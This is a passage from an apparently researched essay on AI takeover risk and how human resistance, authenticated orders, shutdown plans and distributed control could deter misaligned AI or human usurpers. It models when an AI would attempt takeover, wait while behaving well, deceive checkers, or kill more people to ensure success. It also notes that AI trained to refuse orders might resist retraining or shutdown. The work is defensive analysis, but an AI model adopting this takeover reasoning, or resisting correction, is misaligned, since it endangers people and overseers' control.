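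### When would an AI try?

Carlsmith later decided that he had been too vague about why an AI would seek power at all. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, from 2024, he breaks the decision into five factors:

- how much the AI would value the world it would control after a takeover
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
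- how bad a failed attempt would be for it
- how satisfied it would be with its best alternative to a takeover.

In a later essay, Carlsmith applies much the same framework to an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company and would have a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her choice depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants money she could spend only as a fugitive, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

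Let p be the AI's probability of success, W the value it places on success (after subtracting anything it dislikes doing along the way), F the value of failure and S the value of not trying. An AI that maximises expected value attempts a takeover if

pW + (1 − p)F > S, or p > (S − F)/(W − F).

The payoffs and probabilities here are illustrative. If W = 1, F = 0 and S = 0.3, the AI attempts a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 30%. If resistance cuts that chance from 90% to 70%, the AI still tries, but is less likely to succeed. An equal cut, from 40% to 20%, prevents the attempt.

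Resistance can also change the payoffs.

| What people do | W | F | S | The AI tries if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 30% |
| Wreck half of what the AI wants as they lose | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 60% |
| Make failure much worse for the AI | 1 | −1 | 0.3 | 65% |
| Plan to shut the AI down even if it behaves | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 5% |

Wrecking what the AI wants resembles Carlsmith's example of a conqueror who would gladly rule a kingdom in peace, but might not want it if taking it meant destroying it with nuclear weapons. The last row has the same effect as a higher risk of shutdown in Saklakov's model, where hostility towards an AI gives it more reason to attack.

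*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) also observes that disempowering humanity would have downsides for an AI, and that we shouldn't expect it to try if these outweigh the benefits. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk could skip this comparison because they assumed an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. The risk of failure deters only AIs that have a real chance of losing, so such an AI can ignore it, and if it dislikes one method it can choose another.

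It may not work even then. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* guesses that an AI whose values barely overlap with ours would see almost no value in any alternative to a takeover. If S were 0.02 and failure carried no penalty, a 2% chance of success would be enough for the AI to try. But an AI that holds back today can still attack later, and that option could be worth a lot to it.

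### Routes that bypass human choice

Suppose, again for illustration, that the total risk of an AI takeover is 20%, and half of that comes from routes that leave people nothing to decide, such as a disease that kills them without warning. The other half comes from routes that depend on people yielding to threats or agreeing to help. If greater stubbornness halves the AI's chance of success on those routes, they contribute 5 percentage points instead of 10, and the total falls to 15%. If people never yielded or helped, the total would still be 10%.

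More generally, if a share c of the risk depends on human choice and resistance removes a fraction h of that share, the remaining risk is

R × (1 − ch).

If c and h are both one half, the risk falls by a quarter. Someone who thinks four-fifths of the risk depends on human choice should expect the same stubbornness to cut the total risk by 40%, from 20% to 12%.

The formula assumes that the AI doesn't switch routes. Carlsmith discusses the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which an AI with a rule against lying or killing finds a plan that doesn't technically break it. An AI could treat human obstacles the same way. If governments won't yield to threats, it might spend longer deceiving them. If half the risk that resistance removed came back through other routes, the total would be 17.5%, not 15%.

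Some resistance instead hinders several routes at once. Most scenarios combine routes, and the AI usually needs people to give it access, money or machines before it can attack anyone. Refusing these early would make both the threats and the surprise attack harder. If this made every route a quarter less likely to succeed, the risk would fall to 15%, the same as if only threats and bargains became half as likely to succeed. These refusals would be less dramatic than defying an ultimatum, and people would have to make them before they knew they were in danger.

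Stubbornness probably matters more for power grabs by people than for takeovers by AI, because a human usurper needs helpers until machines can replace them. One estimate, by nonplus, put the chance of such a power grab at 23%.

### Waiting, hiding or striking harder

An AI that is unlikely to win today may wait. Suppose it has a 40% chance of success now and would have an 80% chance in two years, but there is a 25% chance that people will discover its plans first and leave it with nothing. With the original payoffs, waiting is worth 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, attacking now is worth 0.4 and giving up the plan is worth 0.3, so it waits.

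If better inspections raised the chance of discovery to 70%, waiting would be worth only 0.24 and the AI would do best to attack now. If people had also cut the chance that an immediate attack would succeed to 20%, the AI would do best to give up the plan. Better detection can therefore lead an AI to attack sooner unless people are also ready to defeat the attack.

Carlsmith thinks some misaligned systems might wait in this way, behaving well long after people start using them, because openly seeking power isn't yet worth the risk. An AI that had been cooperating might later decide the risk was worth taking, for instance if other misaligned AIs had thrown the world into chaos.

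Resistance can also give an AI a reason to kill more people at the start. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when one nuclear power would strike another first. If π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can hit back, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of attacking, then the prize must be worth at least

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

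With illustrative values of 1 for I and 10 for D, the prize must be worth at least 12 if the first strike has a 50% chance of preventing retaliation, but only about 2.2 if the chance is 90%. Resistance therefore deters an attacker if it would survive a first strike, but may encourage an attack if a big enough strike could remove it. A few thousand officers in known locations are easier to remove than a population that can cut the power from anywhere.

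Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar conclusion in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks weaker AIs would probably kill a larger share of people, because they would be less confident of winning any other way. But he adds that sparing people could help an AI keep human allies for a while.

### Extinction, lasting loss of control and temporary catastrophe

An AI may also misjudge resistance. With the original payoffs, an AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of success will attack even if its real chance is 20%. Russia's leaders underestimated Ukrainian resistance in 2022, and the war has killed hundreds of thousands of people.

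The next table compares a world where people resist little with three where they resist more. All the figures are illustrative. In the first three rows, a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, and every failed attempt causes a temporary catastrophe.

| Resistance | AI attempts a takeover | Takeover | Extinction (included in takeover) | Temporary catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 30% | 20% | 5% | 10% |
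| More, but the AI doesn't foresee it | 30% | 15% | 3.75% | 15% |
| More, and the AI foresees it | 20% | 15% | 3.75% | 5% |
| More, and the AI kills more people to be sure of winning | 20% | 15% | 6% | 5% |

Greater resistance lowers the risk of takeover to 15% in all three cases. But if the resistance surprises the AI, temporary catastrophes become more common, because attempts that would have succeeded now fail. If the AI responds with a deadlier attack, extinction becomes more likely than it was with little resistance.

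A catastrophe that begins with a failed takeover attempt might become permanent if the damage leaves people too weak to stop another AI. People might instead respond with worldwide bans that make the next attempt much harder.

Greenblatt guesses that a successful AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance that nobody is left alive within 300 years. About 15 percentage points of that extinction risk come from AIs expanding their industry after they have won, about five from the takeover itself, and around four from AIs that specifically want to kill people. Most of this risk arises after people have already lost, so fighting back could do little to reduce it unless it prevented the takeover.

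These guesses are very uncertain. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. A commenter on his notes sees no more than a 10–15% chance that they would care even a little. If the commenter is right, extinction would be far more likely after a takeover.

### What published estimates assume about people

Few published estimates come with an explanation of how much resistance the forecaster expects. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several prominent people's estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Elon Musk has said about 20%, Dario Amodei 10–25%, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton 10–20%. Some people use the term for extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, so two people who say 20% may be worried about different things.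 Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a figure "is really just making a wild guess". None of these figures comes with an account of what soldiers, voters or governments would do, so nobody can tell whether it already includes the effect of their resistance.

The best recent evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey that asked forecasters for their reasons as well as their estimates. In May and June 2026, they estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before so many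 people could die.

Those forecasts don't measure takeover risk well, because they are about deaths rather than loss of control. They would exclude a bloodless takeover but include a failed attempt that killed a billion people, or a deadly attack by terrorists using AI.

The survey also covered one kind of institutional resistance. The median expert saw a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 didn't count, because the company had already released them. The published highlights don't include any forecast by these experts of how much such a restriction would lower the risk of catastrophe.

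Differences over resistance are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If both groups had overlooked resistance and then cut their estimates by a quarter to account for it, the new estimates would be 15% and 0.09%, still more than 160 times apart.

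## Which defences would make resistance count?

Nobody can predict how brave people will be in a crisis, but governments and companies can decide whether refusing to cooperate would achieve anything. Sweden and the Baltic states have prepared their people to resist a foreign army. Some of these preparations would also help against AI, but others work only against an enemy that needs workers or can't imitate the government.

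### Preparing people to resist an invader

Every Swedish household received the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency's *If Crisis or War Comes* (2018), a brochure on storing food, finding shelter and spotting propaganda. It promises that Sweden will never give up if another country attacks, and adds, "All information to the effect that resistance is to cease is false." The next edition, *In case of crisis or war* (2024), repeats the promise without mentioning another country, so it could also cover an attack by an AI.

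This instruction costs almost nothing to print, and it changes what people expect of one another. French gunners fled near Sedan because of a rumour, and Afghan garrisons gave up partly because others had. A Swede who hears that the army has surrendered has an official reason not to believe it, and she knows that her neighbours do too.

Such a rule might have helped Norway in 1940. *Treason Denied*, a newspaper report from that May, quotes Norwegian diplomats who blamed German agents for repeatedly sending troops forged orders to surrender. The diplomats had a motive to say this, since others were blaming traitors in the Norwegian army. But many commanders certainly received no orders and gave up without a fight. In 1949 Norway issued standing orders on what officers must do in an invasion.

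The main objection to Sweden's 2018 rule is that it leaves no way to announce a genuine peace. Finland stopped fighting in March 1940 on terms that preserved its independence, but Finnish soldiers following such a rule would have dismissed the news as enemy propaganda.

Estonian officials took a different approach in early 1991, when they feared a Soviet invasion. *Civilian-Based Resistance in the Baltic States* (Binnendijk and Kepe, 2021) describes their plan, which called for civilians to treat any command that contradicted Estonian law as illegitimate. Civilians were also to refuse information to Soviet authorities, take down street signs and hide essential equipment. The rule about commands works against some forgeries, because people would refuse an illegal order whoever seemed to have sent it, but it fails if the forged order looks lawful. Estonia did not develop the plan further after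 the Moscow coup failed that August.

Lithuania has the most extensive laws and plans for civil resistance. Its law calls for a "total and unconditional" defence that includes resistance by every citizen. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence's *Seimas approves civil resistance readiness strategy* describes a plan from May 2022 to build up people's resilience, will to resist and practical skills. The government budgeted about €114 million for the plan from 2023 to 2025.

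Lithuania's preparations show how the capacity to resist can lag behind the will. The National Audit Office of Lithuania found in *Preparation of Citizens of the Republic of Lithuania for Civil Resistance* (2025) that the country still had no plan in 2023 and 2024 for how unarmed resistance would work in a war. The council meant to advise on the strategy first met almost 17 months after its creation. Of 16 municipalities the auditors examined, 13 had signed agreements with voluntary groups, but only two had planned specific tasks for a war or evacuation. Lithuania has since expanded civil resistance lessons in schools, Euronews (2026) reports. Opposition politicians still find the official approach too bureaucratic, according to LRT's *Lithuanian opposition presents alternative defence plan, calling for total defence concept* (2026).

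The Baltic states also count on NATO. Binnendijk and Kepe treat civil resistance as a way to prepare for the arrival of allied armies, not as a substitute for them. People facing a worldwide AI takeover would have no allies abroad to wait for.

The political scientist Gene Sharp argues in *Civilian-Based Defense* (1990) that every ruler depends on other people's cooperation. A trained population could therefore defeat an invader or usurper without an army by withholding that cooperation while keeping its own government running in parallel. The best method depends on what the attacker wants. When France and Belgium occupied Germany's Ruhr region in 1923, partly for its coal, miners went on strike and transport workers refused to move the coal.

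Sharp expected attackers to kill resisters, though fewer than in a guerrilla war. He also doubted that ordinary noncooperation would work against an attacker who wanted only a naval base or a mine. A self-sufficient AI would be a more extreme case, since it might want all the land and energy but need nobody's help. Sharp's approach is therefore most useful while an AI or a usurper still needs workers. The approach also requires preparation, because people are usually confused at first. Norwegians took months to work out how to resist the German occupation, and an AI might not give people that long.

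Sharp argues for nonviolence partly because it can win over the attacker's soldiers, whose sympathy sabotage could lose. Robots have no sympathy, so this reason for avoiding sabotage is weaker against an AI. Sharp also accepted removing key parts from machines if it endangered nobody.

### Checking whether an order is real

The Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency already warns people about fake videos and voice recordings. It advises them to confirm serious news with official sources and to keep a battery-powered radio so they can hear the public channel P4 in a power cut. But if an attacker controlled or could imitate that channel, this advice would lead people to the forgery. Instead of faking a surrender announcement, the attacker could also forge an order to fire a missile, as U3 does in Clymer's story, or to reconnect a data centre.

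One defence is to authenticate orders with codes kept offline, by calling back, or by sending someone in person. Another is to require the same order to arrive through several channels. Suppose there are three channels and the attacker has an independent 20% chance of controlling each. If it controls a channel, it can both forge orders and block real ones there.

| Channels that must agree | Chance that a forged order gets through | Chance that the attacker can block a real order |
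|---|---|---|
| Any one | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Any two | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.8% | 48.8% |

Different orders need different rules. A commander might require all three channels before standing down or launching an attack, but only one before disconnecting a suspect computer for an hour. Sweden could use a rule like this to announce a real peace.

The extra checks take time, which may be short in a war. They also help much less if the same AI runs all three channels, because the channels are then no longer independent. Authentication shows only who sent an order. The sender may have believed a lie, or may be a president who is planning a coup and legitimately holds the codes.

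### Keeping people where they can refuse

An authentic order can still be wrong, so somebody has to be able to refuse it. Keeping people in every job that AI can do would be very expensive, but it would be cheaper to keep them only at the few points that an attacker can't bypass, such as loading weapons, connecting new data centres to the grid and repairing the machines that make chips. In the earlier example of a plot that needed five units, the plotter gained most by replacing the last unit that could refuse.

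These people would also need time to think, information from outside their own organisation, and protection from dismissal. If a leader can replace anyone who refuses, keeping a human in the post only delays the leader until someone more obedient arrives. Requiring another body to approve dismissals would help, although it would also make incompetent people harder to remove.

Competition is the main obstacle. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours that once AI is better at surgery, putting a human surgeon in charge will look irresponsible, like letting a child perform surgery on "Take Your Kid to Work Day". He is probably right about surgery, where using a worse surgeon would lead to deaths every week. The argument is weaker for connecting a data centre, where waiting a day for a human decision might cost only money. It is strongest for weapons in wartime,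 where refusal could also matter most.

Plans for defending against an invasion can make it harder for people to refuse to help a usurper. In a war, Sweden can require people aged 16 to 70 to stay in their jobs or do other essential work. That would keep hospitals open, but a usurper who controlled the government could use the same power to break a general strike. Such a law needs an exception for people who refuse to help an illegitimate ruler, and a way of deciding who qualifies for it.

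### Running essential services without AI

People will be more willing to disconnect an AI if hospitals and power grids can run without it. The governor in the earlier example had to be 75% sure that an AI was to blame before he would help with a shutdown. If manual fallbacks halved the harm from a mistaken shutdown, he would need to be only 60% sure.

Sweden follows this logic on a small scale when it advises households to be able to manage alone for a week, with stored water, cash and phone numbers on paper. The Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency began sending advice to 130,000 workplaces as well in January 2026, according to its *New brochure to strengthen the role of businesses in total defence* (2026). A hospital would need much more preparation, such as printed records, equipment that works without a network, and nurses who have practised using both.

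It is easy to resent paying for fallback staff and equipment that seem wasted in every year without an emergency. Skills also fade, and a fallback that works during an afternoon drill may fail on the tenth day of an emergency. As AI improves, even a good fallback will fall further behind the normal service. Regular drills would at least show the size of that gap before anyone had to rely on the fallback.

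### Spreading control over AI

*AI-enabled coups* recommends that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could require approval from several senior officials, and judges could perhaps have a veto. If a plotter had an independent 50% chance of winning over each of three officials, the chance of winning over all three would be 12.5%.

The same rule can block a good decision. If each official had a 90% chance of approving a justified shutdown, all three would approve it only about 73% of the time. It therefore makes sense to require many approvals for using force or connecting AI to weapons, and few for a brief stop.

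Davidson and his colleagues also want armies to buy AI from several independent companies, and different human teams to control different stages of its development. A company could take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies in several places. Any later change to the model would change its fingerprint, though a matching fingerprint can't rule out a secret loyalty planted during training. These measures slow research. Davidson's team admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, and that burdensome ones would be easiest to remove. But a leader can't cancel some of them alone, such as contract terms that bind both a company and a government.

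Cotra proposes two rules for AI companies. First, they would have to let anyone buy access to any model they use internally, so that a company couldn't keep its strongest AI to itself. Second, they would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise. A third party would have to check that companies followed both rules.

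Selling access would also give more people dangerous abilities. *AI-enabled coups* suggests a compromise in which the most dangerous abilities, such as weapons design, would go only to a range of trusted bodies. The company would then have less exclusive power, but outsiders, lacking access themselves, would depend on those bodies to speak up.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Training AI to obey the law is harder than it sounds. In *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, Davidson (2026) imagines General Rennick commanding an armoured corps of robots through an AI. He tells it that foreign agents have compromised the government and orders it to seize the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon. Unlike a gun, an AI could recognise this as a coup and refuse.

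In a second version, Rennick has a memo from the Justice Department office whose legal opinions bind the executive branch. The office concludes that the order is lawful. The AI finds the reasoning unsound, but doesn't know that the head of the office is an associate of Rennick's. It may be helping a coup if it obeys, but refusing would put its own reading of the law above that of a legitimate legal authority.

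The AI could wait for a court to decide. Waiting would do little harm if the order was to occupy parliament, but a lot of harm if a real invasion was under way. Davidson lists a slow chain of command as a separate hard case.

A third order, which is legal, requires an AI to move control of a fully automated army from thousands of officers to one terminal. Whoever held the terminal, including a thief, could then direct the whole force. Obeying the law doesn't help here, just as it didn't help German officials after the Enabling Act. The AI would need a further rule against concentrating power, but people disagree about how much concentration is too much. An AI with such a rule might also obstruct a government that was lawfully reorganising its army.

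Refusal by AI also has a weakness that refusal by people usually lacks. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so a general who found an argument that fooled one copy could fool them all. Using models from different companies would help if the companies had trained them differently.

The greater danger is that an AI which learns to overrule people for good reasons may also overrule them for bad ones, for example when they want to retrain it or switch it off. A narrower rule would let the AI refuse to help but forbid it to lie, commit sabotage or resist being stopped. Under that rule, Rennick could still order his engineers to retrain the AI until it obeyed, so the rule works only if retraining needs the approval of people he doesn't command.

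### Deciding in advance who can switch AI off

A shutdown plan must specify who can give the order, what evidence they need and how the people who receive the order can verify it. OpenAI has dealt with part of the problem since its pause in the autumn of 2026. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

That is fast, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In the attack on Hugging Face, 700 agents had joined before outsiders understood what was happening. The system also can't stop copies running on computers that OpenAI doesn't control. And if the company's chief executive were the usurper, he could stop every model except the one that was loyal to him.

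Giving a regulator or court its own power to order a stop would reduce that last risk. To limit abuse, the order could expire after three days unless a second body confirmed it. Even a short stop might harm patients or halt trains unless the fallbacks worked. An attacker could also forge a stop order for the systems monitoring it. To guard against this, a plan could require people to take over the monitoring before those systems went offline.

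The kind of shutdown an AI expects also affects its choices. A brief stop, after which a well-behaved system runs again, gives it less reason to attack than permanent deletion does. But a misaligned AI would still have a reason to hide, since a careful inspection during the stop might reveal its goals.

### Promising never to yield

A promise never to yield is meant to make threats useless. Sharp argues that when people reduce their resistance to stop an attacker's brutality, the attacker learns that brutality works. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Czechoslovak government at first refused to cooperate, and the Soviets couldn't set up a new one. Sharp thinks the defeat began when Czechoslovak leaders agreed to compromise in Moscow. They were negotiating under enormous pressure, so it isn't clear how much longer they could have refused.

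Sweden's promise is probably more useful at home than as a deterrent, since a timid country could print the same words. The promise becomes more believable if no single leader has the power to surrender. Shulman's imagined AI, which threatens leaders one at a time, could not then make a whole country surrender by frightening one of them.

But if nobody in a country can surrender, it may also be unable to make peace. In the earlier bargaining example, people who refused anything less than half ended up in a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Governments could make a narrower promise, refusing to hand over weapons or the power to shut AI down under threat but staying free to negotiate over computing power or legal protections.

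False alarms are a separate danger, especially if the response is automatic. Suppose a government commits to destroying its data centres whenever an alarm signals an AI attack, and this lowers the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 0.5%. If an attack would cause 1,000 points of harm, the commitment prevents 5 points of harm a year on average. But if there is a 2% chance each year of a false alarm that causes 300 points of harm, false alarms add 6 points a year on average. The commitment is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a false alarm is below about 1.7%. A person who checks the alarm first would prevent some mistakes, but the AI might then expect to be able to deceive that person.

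### Making offers to AI systems

Making peace more attractive to the AI can also discourage a takeover. In the earlier example, if an offer raised the value of peace from 0.3 to 0.6, the AI would attack only if its chance of success was above 60%, rather than 30%.

The AI also has to believe the offer. If it thought there was a 50% chance that people would break their promise and shut it down, leaving it with 0.05, peace would be worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325, and the seemingly generous offer would achieve almost nothing.

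Goldstein suggests that people could make peace with AI systems last by measuring AI capabilities better, so that both sides agreed more closely on who would win a war, and by capping improvements, so that the balance didn't keep shifting. They could also grant AI systems citizenship, or even a democratic state with its own territory. Each side would then have something to lose, and borders would give both a visible limit to respect. More modestly, they could let AI systems own property and make contracts that courts enforce. People could start by keeping small promises, so that an AI had some evidence before it had to trust a large one.

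An offer that makes peace attractive to an AI can also make an attack easier. An AI state might become the protected headquarters that Karnofsky imagined, and an AI could use money to pay human allies. Capping AI's capabilities avoids this, but rival countries would have to agree to the cap. Offers also do little to discourage an AI that wants everything, and some people would find it outrageous to reward a machine for not attacking them.

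Offers work best alongside refusals, because an AI that expects people to give in to threats has no reason to accept half of anything.

### Defences that help against one threat and worsen the other

A safeguard against a misaligned AI may strengthen a human usurper, or the reverse.

| Measure | Against a misaligned AI | Against a human usurper |
|---|---|---|
| People in key posts | Helps until machines can do their jobs | Helps if the usurper can't replace them |
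| Manual fallbacks | Make a shutdown easier to bear | Make it easier to drop a disloyal company's AI, but can help a ruler outlast a strike |
| Authenticated orders | Stop many forgeries | Do little against a leader with genuine codes |
| Several AI suppliers | Help if at least one system is trustworthy | Help against secret loyalties |
| Selling access to internal models | May spread a dangerous system | Ends exclusive access |
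| AI that can refuse orders | May make it harder to correct | Helps |
| Shutdown power in one person's hands | Allows a fast response | Could disable the usurper's opponents |
| Citizenship and votes for AI | May make peace more attractive | Gives votes to whoever controls the copies |

The sharpest conflict is over how many companies should be near the front. Cotra notes that several equally capable companies would prevent any one from dominating, but that a tight race leaves each less time to make its AI safe. Merging them into one national project would end the domestic race, but it would also put the most powerful AI under a few people's control, with no rival able to check that AI for secret loyalties. *AI-enabled coups* therefore advises against a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

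Independent audits avoid much of this conflict. An auditor looking for a hidden goal doesn't need to know whether a chief executive planted it or it arose by accident in training. But companies would have to open their training data and code to outsiders, which takes time and risks leaks. The auditors would probably need AI to examine so much material, and that AI would have to come from outside the company being audited, because the company's own systems might share the hidden goal.
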